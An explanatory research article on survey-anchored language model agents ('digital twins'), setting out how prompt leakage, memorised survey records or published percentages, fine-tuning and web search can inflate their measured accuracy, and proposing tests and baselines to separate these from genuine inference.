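# Inference or memorisation: how to tell whether survey-anchored language model agents leak held-out answers

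## Survey-anchored agents and the possible sources of a correct answer

A survey-anchored agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that receives one real person's answers to a survey and predicts how the same person answered another question. Because surveys are slow and expensive, researchers hope that such agents can predict answers to questions a survey left out, or test a questionnaire before anyone pays for interviews. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for agents that predicted attitudes to retirement. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common term "digital twin".

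To test an agent, a researcher hides an answer that the person gave and checks whether the model can predict it. The model may infer the answer from the person's other answers, but a correct prediction can also have other sources. Many surveys publish their results, and some also release individual records, so if a model was trained on a large part of the internet, its training data may already include the answer. The prompt, meaning the text the model receives, may also reveal it.

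### Building an agent

Take an invented person, respondent 412 in an invented national survey of 2019. Part of her record looks like this:

| Question | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| Age | 58 |
| Employment | Part-time, school office |
| Did you vote in the last national election? | Yes |
| How are you managing on your present income? | With some difficulty |
| How much do you trust the courts? | A fair amount |
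| How much do you trust the police? | A fair amount |
| How much do you trust parliament? | Not much |

The last row is the target item, the question whose real answer the researcher withholds. The researcher deletes that row and writes out the others as plain text. These question-and-answer pairs are the history. The researcher then adds an instruction along the lines of "These are one person's answers to a survey. Predict how the same person would answer the next question", followed by the target item and its options, such as "A great deal", "A fair amount", "Not much" and "None at all". The model picks an option, and the researcher compares it with the real answer and repeats the process for respondent 413. The term "agent" overstates what this involves, since the researcher uses the same model for every respondent and changes only the prompt.

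Real histories are much longer. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions. They built the twins from all the answers except those to a set of questions on heuristics and biases, which they held out for testing.

A simpler kind of agent receives only demographics, such as age, sex, education and income. Two people with the same demographics produce the same prompt, so the model cannot tell them apart. Even for groups, the results can be poor. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that their answers for demographic groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

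Agents at the other end receive an interview transcript, like those that Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built for 1,052 people. A transcript can include reasons and life events that no multiple-choice question asks about. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar series of conditions, from a bare description of the national population up to a person's own free text. Each step gives the model more information, but also adds places in the prompt where the answer could appear. A rich prompt doesn't guarantee an accurate poll either. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with Republicans and Black adults among the groups they get most wrong.

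### Right about the crowd, wrong about the people

Individual accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded answers. For numerical answers, researchers often use correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also received higher predictions. Correlation ignores a constant error, so an agent that adds two points to everyone's answer on a long scale has a perfect correlation even though none of its predictions match.

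Total variation distance ignores individuals altogether. It compares the percentages choosing each option among real people, p, with the percentages among agents, q:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p − q|, summed over the answer options.

Zero means identical distributions and one means no overlap at all. Suppose that 60 of 100 people answer "yes" to a question and 40 answer "no". Here are four invented sets of agents for those 100 people, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0 for the correlation:

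| Agents' predictions | Individual accuracy | Correlation | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 60% | undefined | 0.40 |
| 60 "yes" and 40 "no", dealt out at random | 52% on average | 0 on average | 0 |
| 60 "yes" and 40 "no", every "no" going to someone who said "yes" | 20% | −0.67 | 0 |
| 60 "yes" and 40 "no", with 50 "yes" and 30 "no" on the right people | 80% | 0.58 | 0 |

Three of the four match the distribution perfectly, but their accuracy ranges from 20% to 80%. So a perfect TVD is possible without information about any individual. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high, since answering "yes" for everyone scores 60% without using the history.

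The gap between matching a population and matching its individual members widens when many questions are considered together. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treats each person as a complete set of 100 answers and measures how far real people are from their nearest simulated counterpart. On its scale, a second sample of real people would score 1, and higher scores are worse. A simple generator that drew each answer separately from the real percentages reproduced every question's distribution, but scored 1.16 on the World Values Survey because it produced combinations of answers that real people seldom give. Six language models prompted with demographics and a few of the simulated person's earlier answers did even worse, scoring 1.20 to 1.28.

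### Seven ways to get "Not much"

Suppose the agent for respondent 412 correctly answers "Not much". What could have produced that?

Researchers hope that agents infer answers, predicting them from the history and general knowledge without access to the recorded answer or the survey's published results. For example, people who trust the courts often trust parliament rather less, and money worries may lower trust further. A model that has learned such patterns can apply them to people and questions that no survey has covered, as long as the history bears on the question, but it will miss opinions that are out of character.

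Prompt leakage occurs when the history contains the answer, or something close to it. If 412 had also agreed that "parliament cannot be relied on", the model would only need to copy. Copying works as well on a new survey as on a famous old one, but it stops working once the near-duplicate is removed. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions to prevent what they call "direct answer retrieval".

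Where leakage begins is a matter of judgment, though. Trust in the courts is a sibling item, meaning a question from the same battery as the target or one that measures nearly the same thing. It narrows the answer down without stating it. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models estimate poll percentages, and counted a model as "worth" 20 respondents if its estimates were as accurate, on average, as a poll of 20 random people. They then put the real results for half of a poll's questions in the prompt. When those included a sibling of the target, the worth of the strongest models rose more than fivefold. Without a sibling, four strong models gained 28% to 41%. These are estimates for whole populations, but siblings probably help individual predictions in much the same way.

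A correct answer can also come from the model's training. Training exposure means that the survey's records or results were in the training data, whether or not the model retained them. Record memorisation means that the model retained an individual's answers and can reproduce them. For example, suppose the 2019 data file was on a public website, with one row per respondent, and the model memorised it. Respondent 412's age, job and other answers would then identify her row, and the model could recall the held-out answer from it. Such a model would get even her most unusual opinions right, but memorisation would not help it predict the answers of people outside the file, or 412's own answers if she has since changed her mind.

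Survey files mostly hold numerical codes, which look little like a history written out in words, and this should make memorised answers harder to retrieve. However, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found that small models memorised unconventional text most strongly, including tables flattened into text. Some survey data are also public. Toubia and colleagues released theirs so that others could build twins, and developers of later models could have collected them as training data.

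In aggregate memorisation, the model has retained published figures or findings from the survey but no individual's record. This seems the more likely problem, because reports and news stories often repeat headline percentages. If 55% of the public answered "Not much" in 2019, a model that predicts "Not much" for everyone is right 55% of the time, and more often if it has also retained the breakdown by age or party. Such a model does well on typical people but fails on those whose answers differ from most of their group's, and on anything that has shifted since publication.

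Bang and colleagues report a result that suggests memorisation, though it rests on only 21 questions. The questions came from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running and widely cited American survey. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on them, compared with 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. Models generally do better on American questions, but that can hardly explain the whole gap, since the best model was worth only 49 respondents on recent polls that came mainly from the United States and Western Europe.

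A model may also have seen the questionnaire without seeing any answers to it. Codebooks and journal articles explain which questions belong together and what the scales mean. This familiarity would help the model predict how new respondents answer the same questionnaire, but would help less if someone rewrote the questions. The nearest evidence comes from exams. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, falls when the wording changes. It is unclear how far this result applies to opinion questions, which have no single right answer.

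A correct answer may also come from fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples. Several groups now fine-tune models on survey answers. If the set contains 412's own answer, the result may still be record memorisation. If it contains other people's answers to the target item, the model has learned how people like 412 respond to it, as a conventional statistical model would. That helps with new people but helps less with new questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites this pattern in a model that Kim and Lee fine-tuned on the GSS, which predicted missing answers well but answers to never-asked questions less well. The same caution applies to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), whose model had a 12% lower TVD than a demographic statistical model on held-out questions, because those questions came from survey families that the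 training had already covered.

Live web search is the easiest source of correct answers to rule out. A model with a search tool can look up last week's poll as easily as one from 2019, so testing it on data newer than the model doesn't prevent leaks. Search helps with any answer that somebody has published, but not with restricted data. Bang and colleagues ran their models without search.

### Would the answer change without the survey?

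Several of these routes can contribute to the same prediction, and the prediction looks the same whichever ones produced it. It helps to ask whether the prediction would change if this survey had been absent from training.

Zhang and colleagues gave this idea an exact form. For any training example x,

memorisation of x = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x).

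To measure it, they trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model received a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and 300 did not. For surveys, x would be the whole survey, and performance would be accuracy on the target items. If agents scored 72% with the survey in training and 66% without it, training on the survey would account for six points. The other 66 would include prompt leakage as well as inference, because removing a survey from training does not change the prompt.

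Zhang and colleagues found that text with many near-copies gets a low memorisation score, since removing one copy leaves the rest in place. A well-known poll figure may appear on hundreds of pages, so deleting one news story would change nothing, even if the model could recite the figure. For aggregate memorisation, the comparison therefore makes sense only if it removes every trace of the survey.

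Outside researchers cannot run this experiment on a commercial model because they do not control its training data, and training hundreds of versions would cost far too much. The practical checks are all attempts to approximate the experiment.

### When memorised answers do harm

Whether memorisation matters depends on what the agent is for. If an archive has lost part of its copy of the 2019 survey and wants to recover the missing answers, memorisation is helpful, and it doesn't matter whether the model reaches the answers by reasoning or recall.

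Answers that nobody ever recorded are a harder case. Published percentages may still help to fill them in. But if the model has memorised records, a researcher who tests the method by hiding known answers will overestimate how well it fills in missing ones, because only the hidden answers were in the public file.

If a model has memorised some answers, its score on the old survey can overstate its accuracy on new people. Suppose a model can recite the answers of 30% of respondents and infers the rest with 60% accuracy. It scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72% on the old survey, but about 60% on new people. New questions raise the same problem.

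Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state the general condition, which they call "no training leakage". A test misleads when the researcher's sample is more likely to have been in the training data than the population the researcher cares about, and the model does better on material it was trained on. A random sample from a fixed archive is therefore a fair test of performance on that archive, but not on next year's survey. They add that if the researcher uses the whole archive, the result describes only that archive.

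### Leakage or knowledge of the world?

Under the strict standard that Ludwig and colleagues set for claims of predictive power, a model's having absorbed published poll results would count as leakage. Exposure can help a model even when it cannot recite the text, so a failed attempt to extract the text does not rule out leakage. Telling a model to ignore what it has absorbed does not work either. When they gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills before the US Congress, it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to disregard everything after each bill's introduction, it still completed 330.

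The opposing view is that a model may legitimately use earlier polls, as human forecasters do. Bang and colleagues treat earlier results as one more source of information, and a very good one. For 44 questions that a poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats a model's knowledge of population distributions as an ability to be measured, with memorisation of the exact test questions as a separate concern. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that models should have general knowledge but avoid memory of specific events.

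Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask whether the information would be available when someone uses the agent in practice. An agent predicting a 2027 survey can fairly use the 2019 figures on trust in parliament, but those figures are leakage in a test on the 2019 survey if the test is meant to show how the agent would do on a question nobody has asked yet.

Even where an agent may fairly use published results, they describe a population, so a correct answer drawn from them should not be credited to the respondent's history. An agent that answers "Not much" for respondent 412 because most people did would give the same answer for her neighbour and be wrong, because the neighbour trusts parliament a great deal.

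## How accurate an agent should be without memorised answers

Suppose agents like respondent 412's get 72% of a survey's held-out answers right. That score is suspiciously high only if it exceeds what they could have achieved by inference alone, and a few benchmarks help to estimate that limit.

### Floors and a ceiling

The lowest useful baseline is the score from giving everyone the most common answer to each question. A slightly more demanding baseline is the score of agents that know only a person's age, sex, race and politics. If agents with full histories do no better than these demographics-only agents, the histories add nothing to accuracy.

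A supervised baseline, which is a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers to the target item, sets a higher floor. For respondent 412, it would learn from hundreds of other people how trust in parliament varies with trust in the courts, income and everything else in the file, then use that pattern to predict her answer. Its training data contains neither internet text nor her own answer, so whatever accuracy it reaches is possible without memorisation.

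The usual ceiling on an agent's accuracy is test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again after a short interval. People misread questions, waver between neighbouring options and change their minds, so agreement falls well short of 100%. A model that had memorised the whole file of survey answers would reproduce even the slips, so it could score far above the ceiling.

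However, an agent can score a little above the ceiling set by test-retest agreement without having memorised any answers. Suppose respondent 412 would say "Not much" on nine days out of ten and "A fair amount" on the tenth. Two of her answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but an agent that always predicts "Not much" is right 90% of the time. Agreement is lower because both of her answers vary, while the agent's prediction stays the same. Respondents' memory has the opposite effect, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which raises test-retest agreement.

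### One study with every benchmark

Park and colleagues measured all of these on the same people. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered the core questions of the GSS, a personality questionnaire and some other tasks. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the November 2026 version of the study, the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Each prompt contained up to four target items and left out the person's answers to them. The accuracy figures cover the 150 multiple-choice GSS items left after the researchers removed 27 that duplicated interview questions.

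| Predictor | What it knows about the person | Uses other participants' answers to the target item? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Nothing | No | 35% |
| Most common answer | Nothing | Yes | 59.3% |
| Agent | Demographics | No | 60.4% |
| Agent | Survey history | No | 69.3% |
| Agent | Interview | No | 69.4% |
| Agent | Survey history and interview | No | 72.8% |
| Boosted trees | Survey history and demographics | Yes | 72.6% |
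| Fine-tuned open model | Demographics | Yes | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned open model | Survey history and interview | Yes | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | – | – | 79.5% |

The supervised baseline is boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The open model is Qwen3.5-27B, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Without fine-tuning, it scored 69.0% on the same histories and interviews.

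Agents given just demographics scored only about one point higher than always guessing the most common answer. Adding the survey history raised accuracy by nine more points, which put the agents halfway between that baseline and test-retest agreement. Adding the interview as well brought them two-thirds of the way. Fine-tuning on other people's answers helped little when the model knew only a person's demographics, so the gain depended on having detailed information about the individual.

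The trees needed a lot of data to predict well. Trained on 25 participants' answers to each target item, they scored 57.6%, worse than always guessing the most common answer. With 200 participants they reached 69.8%, and with about 840 they reached 72.6%. So the survey-history agents, which saw nobody's answers to the target items, were roughly as accurate as trees trained on almost 200 people's answers, because something in the language model's original training made up for the missing answers.

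The ceiling also varied with the kind of question. Participants repeated 88.4% of their answers to yes/no items, but only 72.3% on items with an ordered scale, such as 412's "A great deal" to "None at all". A score of 80% would therefore be unremarkable on yes/no items but surprising on ordered-scale items, where it would exceed the participants' own consistency. On items with unordered options, the fine-tuned model scored 85.7%, close to the participants' 86.0%.

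### Private answers to public questions

None of these answers existed before the summer of 2024. Stanford University holds the data, and academic researchers have to apply for access to individual answers. Unless somebody has leaked the file, the model is very unlikely to have memorised the participants' records. The study therefore gives a good idea of how accurate agents can be without memorising records.

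It does not rule out aggregate memorisation, because GSS results are public. For the 132 items that also appeared in the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the GSS, Park and colleagues predicted that every participant would give the most common answer from the public 2022 data. This matched 56.3% of answers, while the survey-history agents matched 68.0% on the same items, so perfect recall of the most common answers would leave about 12 points unexplained. Recall of breakdowns by age, race or party would probably not add much, since a supervised model that used only five demographic attributes scored 62.1% on all 150 items.

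A subtler kind of exposure is harder to dismiss. A model could have learned from public GSS records, and from decades of research on them, how answers to the survey correlate, and could apply this to a new participant's history much as the trees do. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether a model is doing this or using general knowledge of how people think.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer Opus 5.5, every type of agent gained between 3.5 and 4.5 points, and the demographics-only agents gained about as much as those with histories and interviews. A model cannot retrieve one person's record from demographics alone, so this suggests a general improvement. The newer model may contain more information about Americans in general or about the GSS, but the comparison doesn't show which. The researchers also simplified the prompts, though in their tests this made no difference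 to Opus 5.5's accuracy.

### New people or new questions

Fine-tuning can also expose a model to survey answers, but researchers control which ones. A survey can be laid out as a grid with one row per respondent and one column per item. The meaning of a test result depends on which cells the researchers kept out of the fine-tuning data.

| Kept out of fine-tuning | What the model has still seen | What a high score shows |
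|---|---|---|
| Scattered cells | 412's other answers, and other people's answers to the target item | It can fill gaps in this survey |
| Whole respondents | Other people's answers to the target item | It can predict new people on old questions |
| Whole items | 412's other answers | It can predict new questions for familiar people |
| Both | Neither | It can predict new people on new questions |

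Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model belongs in the second row. They divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with a model trained on the other four, so its 75.2% does not measure how well it answers questions that were absent from its training. *Aplaud* (2026) describes a practical need for item splits, which arises when researchers want answers to follow-up questions but cannot afford to contact everyone again. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) makes a similar distinction for groups, between "enhancement", where a model trains on a few answers to a question and predicts the rest, and "generation", where the questions, the respondents' backgrounds or both are new.

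The choice of held-out questions also matters, because an agent can score well without memorised answers on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning on the World Values Survey erased variation between cultures, split 21 questions into training and test sets. The test set deliberately mixed a question with high consensus, a contested one and a culturally sensitive one.

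*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) shows how much the result can depend on which answers are held out. Kim and Lee used GSS answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions, collected between 1972 and 2021, and reduced each question to two options. A language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers. A smaller network, trained on the survey, combined these with profiles it learned for each respondent and each year. Kim and Lee hid answers in three ways. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "agree" response above a randomly chosen "disagree" one, so guessing scores 0.5.

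| Removed from training | AUC | Correlation between predicted and real percentages | Predicted percentages within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 0.868 | Above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | Above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

Removing a single year of answers from training hardly affected the accuracy of individual predictions, because the model could learn from other years. Removing the question entirely reduced accuracy far more, even though the model still trained on the same people's answers to other questions. Much of the accuracy in the first two rows therefore came from training on people's answers to that same question.

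Kim and Lee also worried that closely related questions were revealing answers, so they removed the 50 questions most correlated with a target. The AUC fell only slightly. This is limited reassurance, because the test was of predicting missing years, and the model could still train on the target question in other years. They also found no drop in accuracy for 2021, whose answers came too late to be in the language model's original training data.

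An ordinary prompted model did not have this advantage, so its accuracy did not drop on unasked questions. Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o each person's demographics and answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target. On 2018 data, it was right 70.3% of the time on both scattered answers and unasked questions. Their own model's accuracy fell from 78.7% on scattered answers to 67.2% on unasked questions.

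Later results fit the same pattern. On opinion questions from survey families in its training data, the model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* performed about as well as two models that run on providers' servers, with a TVD of 0.0608 against 0.0616 and 0.0607. On new questions it was worse than both, at 0.0468 against 0.0369 and 0.0331. (All three had lower errors on the new questions, so the comparison only makes sense within each set.)

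No split of the fine-tuning data can undo a model's original training, which may already have included the survey.

### Why the baseline doesn't settle it

An agent can score above the supervised baseline without having memorised the answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses carefully tuned random forests (another method built from decision trees) as an "upper bound" on individual predictions, on the grounds that human answers are not fully predictable. But a particular statistical model's accuracy also depends on its data and design. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 2.6 points higher than the tree-based baseline on answers that it could hardly have memorised.

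That model had interviews to read, which the trees did not. The researchers also gave the trees a numerical summary of each transcript, but it didn't improve on the survey answers alone. Agents that read the transcripts as text scored 7.8 points more than trees that had only the numerical summary. A language model can also bring outside knowledge to a small or unrepresentative sample. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) found that small fine-tuned models often beat conventional baselines at predicting votes when the training sample was biased, such as one made up entirely of students. This is probably because the models combined patterns in the sample with political information from their earlier training. The advantage shrank when only 2% of participants were available for training.

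An agent that scores below the baseline may still have memorised many answers, because poor inference on the rest can pull its score down. Suppose a model has memorised 10% of the answers and infers the rest with 65% accuracy. It scores 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 65% = 68.5%, about 4 points below a baseline like the trees' 72.6%.

Total accuracy is too coarse a measure to show whether an agent has memorised answers, so it helps more to look at which answers the agent gets right. This idea suggests two tests, both reasoned proposals rather than established methods. No published work seems to have used either to detect memorisation, although Park and colleagues report figures close to those each test would need.

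### Answers that nobody would have guessed

The first test uses out-of-character answers, which an agent tends to miss if it relies on inference but could reproduce from a memorised record. If respondent 412, a lifelong critic of the government, had reported "A great deal" of trust in parliament, a supervised baseline might give that answer a probability of 3%.

To run the test, a researcher trains a supervised baseline on other respondents and records the probability it gives to each person's real answer. The researcher then checks how many of the answers given a probability below, say, 10% the agent predicted correctly. Suppose inference alone would get 15% of these unlikely answers right and 70% of all answers. If the model has also memorised a random 30% of the survey answers, the agent's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. The memorisation is much easier to notice on the unlikely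 answers, where accuracy rises from 15% to 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 15% = 40.5%.

The researcher also has to count misses, because an agent that often predicts unlikely answers will occasionally be right. The researcher should therefore measure how often the agent is right when it predicts an answer to which the baseline gave a low probability.

Park and colleagues made a related comparison to test whether agents were merely repeating stereotypes. When agents given a person's survey history disagreed with a demographics-only agent, they matched the real person's answer 59% of the time. Agents that also had the interview matched it 64% of the time. The demographics-only agent was right in about a quarter of these cases. Since the data were private, agents can evidently be right about people who differ from what their demographics suggest without having memorised their records. However, a demographics-only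 agent is a weak standard for judging which answers are unlikely, because a baseline that also used the survey history would have predicted many of them.

An agent can beat even a strong baseline without having memorised the answers. The history may contain a near-duplicate of the target item, or a remark in an interview may explain an opinion that none of the multiple-choice answers suggest. A baseline trained on too few people will also assign low probability to many ordinary answers. The best evidence of memorisation is probably an agent reproducing a respondent's mistakes, such as clicking the wrong option, because nothing else about the person would lead an agent to predict them.

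### Scoring each prediction against two answers

A retest helps find such cases. If respondent 412 clicked "A great deal" by accident, she will probably answer "Not much" two weeks later. A model that memorised her first answer will still predict "A great deal". So memorisation should make an agent more accurate on the original answers than on the retest.

Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers and an agent infers with 70% accuracy, and suppose the model has memorised 30% of the recorded answers. Then:

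accuracy on the recorded answers = 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%

accuracy on the retest = 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 70% = 73%

The six-point gap equals the memorised share (0.3) times the share of answers that people change (0.2). Dividing an observed gap by the share of changed answers would therefore estimate the memorised share.

This assumes that the model is no more likely to have memorised answers that people later repeat than answers that they change. It also assumes that the answers it hasn't memorised are no easier or harder to infer than those it has, that inference predicts both sets of answers equally well, and that only the first set can have been in the training data.

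The assumption about inference is the weakest. A history comes from the same sitting as the recorded answer, so both reflect the person's mood that day, the morning's news, and how carefully they were reading. If respondent 412 was in a bad mood, she may have given low ratings to the courts, the police and parliament together. An agent that sees the first two ratings can predict the third without having memorised anything, but its prediction will match her answer less well if she is asked again in a better mood or after a real change of opinion.

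Park and colleagues scored their agents both ways to check that their results were robust, and their figures show how large this gap can be without memorised answers.

| Agent's information | Accuracy on the recorded answer | Accuracy on the retest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.42% | 60.32% | 0.10 |
| Interview | 69.44% | 68.50% | 0.94 |
| Survey history | 69.29% | 67.65% | 1.64 |
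| Survey history and interview | 72.77% | 70.71% | 2.06 |

Participants changed 20.5% of their answers, so for the survey-history agents the formula would imply that the model had memorised 1.64 ÷ 20.5 = 8% of the records, which is not credible for private data. The gap is nearly zero for demographics, which don't depend on mood, and larger for agents that saw other answers from the same sitting, as expected if the sitting itself caused it.

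To be usable, the test would have to account for this effect. One way is to give a supervised baseline the same histories and score it against both sets of answers. The baseline's gap cannot come from memorised records, so only a larger gap in the agent's scores would suggest memorisation. Another way is to build the agents from the retest answers instead. Mood would then make them match the retest answers better, while a memorised file would still make them match the original answers better. But the changed history might make the record harder for the model to recognise, so the gap could disappear even if the model had memorised the original answers.

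Either way, the researcher needs the same people to answer twice, and few surveys do this within a couple of weeks. After a year or two, more of the changes in people's answers reflect real changes in their views or circumstances, so the gap is weaker evidence about memorisation.

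## Testing what survey data the model has memorised

Accuracy scores are only indirect evidence of memorisation. A researcher can also test for the survey data directly by prompting the model to reproduce them, searching its training text for them, or measuring the probability the model assigns to them.

### What was there to memorise?

The work starts with an exposure inventory, a list of everything about the survey that could have reached the training data. For respondent 412's survey it might look like this:

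| Material | Usual access | What a model could retain |
|---|---|---|
| Microdata (the file with one row per respondent) | Public, registered or private | Individual answers |
| Codebook and questionnaire | Public | Question wording, answer options, the meaning of each code |
| Published tables | Public | Percentages for the population and for groups |
| Journal articles and news stories | Public or paywalled | Headline percentages, links between answers |
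| Code repositories | Public | Scripts that turn codes into labels, and sometimes a copy of the microdata |

Access to microdata varies widely. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) uses respondents from the 2022 GSS, which anyone can download. Other archives make users register and accept conditions. Registration keeps out the crawlers that collect training text, but a student could still upload a copy with their coursework. Some records, like those of Park and colleagues, are private.

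Each entry also needs a release date, because a survey's answers may be published years after fieldwork ends. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich, 2025) used a 2023 Spanish disability survey whose records were released in April 2024. That was after the stated training cutoffs of GPT-4o (October 2023) and Llama 3.3 (December 2023), and in the same month as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cutoff. The 2020 edition had been public since April 2022, so all three models could have been trained on its records.

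Finally, the researcher should check that the target item appears in each source. A public file may leave out sensitive questions, and a report may give percentages for only a tenth of the questionnaire.

### Why a percentage is easier to retain than a row

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, and each error shifts its parameters slightly. Text that appears once usually leaves little trace, but the effect grows quickly with repetition. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Developers now delete many duplicates before training, which removes extra copies of a data file but not repeated reports of a poll result that journalists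 have worded differently.

Respondent 412's row in the file might read "412, 58, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3". The last 3 means "Not much", but that meaning is given only in a separate codebook. To use the row, the model would have to turn the words of her history into codes, match them to the right row, find the right column and turn the code back into an answer. A sentence such as "55% of the public have not much trust in parliament" requires none of these steps, because it contains both the topic and the answer.

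Surveys also produce far more codes than percentages. A survey of 2,000 people with 300 four-option questions produces 600,000 codes but only 1,200 headline percentages. Archives often distribute microdata as compressed files for statistics programs, and a crawler looking for readable text may skip these files. It is more likely to collect a plain-text copy from a code repository.

### Can a history identify one person?

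For a model to look up respondent 412's answer, her history would have to distinguish her row from everyone else's. Information theory gives a way to check. If a share p of people would give a certain answer, the answer carries −log₂ p bits of information. An answer that half of people give carries one bit, and an answer that one person in four gives carries two. If H is the total for the history and N the number of rows in the file, then

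expected number of chance matches = N × 2^(−H).

With some invented shares, the calculation for respondent 412 looks like this:

| Part of the history | Share of people it fits | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Age 58 | 1 in 64 | 6.0 |
| Part-time, school office | 1 in 128 | 7.0 |
| Voted | 7 in 10 | 0.5 |
| Managing with some difficulty | 1 in 4 | 2.0 |
| A fair amount of trust in the courts | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
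| A fair amount of trust in the police | 7 in 10 of those who trust the courts to the same degree | 0.5 |
| Total | | 17.0 |

The last share is conditional because people who trust the courts also tend to trust the police, so the second answer adds less. A full calculation would condition every answer on all those above it, which usually lowers the total.

In a file of 2,000 people, the expected number of others who match by chance is 2,000 × 2^(−17), or about 0.015, so 412 is almost certainly unique. In a file of 69,448 people, close in size to the GSS data that Kim and Lee used, the expected number would be about 0.5. Three more bits, for example from one question with eight equally common answers, would raise H to 20 and lower that number to about 0.07. Real histories contain hundreds of answers, so their H is far higher.

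Most of the 17 bits come from her age and job rather than her opinions, so even a prompt with only demographics may identify someone if the details are specific enough. Huang and Lee's prompts gave exact age, family income, education, religion, sex and position on a seven-point party scale, which together probably single out many of the 3,544 respondents in the 2022 GSS. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) used only four broad attributes, such as age band and region. Each set of 500 simulated people had only 57 to 120 different prompts, so the prompts could not have identified individual records.

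Uniqueness makes lookup possible but not likely, because the file must also have been in the training data, the model must have retained the row, and the prompt must elicit it. A language model continues text rather than searching its training data for a matching row. It reproduces a memorised passage most readily when the prompt repeats the words that came before it, which a rewritten history does not do.

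Even if the model has retained only some of the survey file, and not respondent 412's exact row, it might give a similar respondent's answer. That would be a crude version of what a supervised baseline does, and it would get her out-of-character answers wrong.

### Asking for the published results

In a recall probe, researchers ask a model to reproduce survey data without giving it the information to infer them. In the simplest kind, they ask for published percentages. Huang and Lee asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the distributions of answers to two questions in the 2022 GSS, one on whether vaccines are safe and the other on how much confidence people had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The prompt described no respondent and told the model to answer only if it recalled the figures. In all 60 runs, ten for each model and question,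 the model replied that it did not recall them.

Sixty refusals are weaker evidence against memorisation than they sound. The instruction invited the model to decline, and repeating a question ten times adds little when the model's settings keep its output fairly constant. The model may also have refused despite knowing the answer, because developers train commercial models to decline rather than risk inventing a figure. Huang and Lee call their probe preliminary and say it does not rule out exposure to individual GSS records.

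The main experiment gives some indirect evidence that the models refused because they had not memorised the percentages. About 26% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the three models predicted that answer for 0%, 5% and 1% of people. A model that had memorised the percentages and used them would be unlikely to predict that answer so rarely.

But a model may have retained percentages without using them when it answers as one person at a time. Across nine pairings of a model with a set of survey options, Doudkin found an average error of 6.27 percentage points when the model estimated what share of the population would choose each option. The error was 12.39 points when the same model answered as up to 500 simulated people in turn. Poor predictions for individuals are therefore weak evidence that a model has not retained the published results.

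### What happens when refusal is not an option

Doudkin also shows how much a recall probe depends on its wording. The probes covered six check-all-that-apply questions from surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany. Doudkin named the survey, its wave and the question, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. Three models declined in all 180 calls.

Doudkin then removed the "unknown" option and demanded the models' best recollection. Two of the models complied, in 240 calls. Doudkin compared this prompt with a neutral one that asked for an estimate without naming the survey.

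| | Error with the neutral prompt | Error when forced to recall | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 7.65 points | 7.11 points | 0.54 points |
| Second model | 8.84 points | 7.27 points | 1.57 points |

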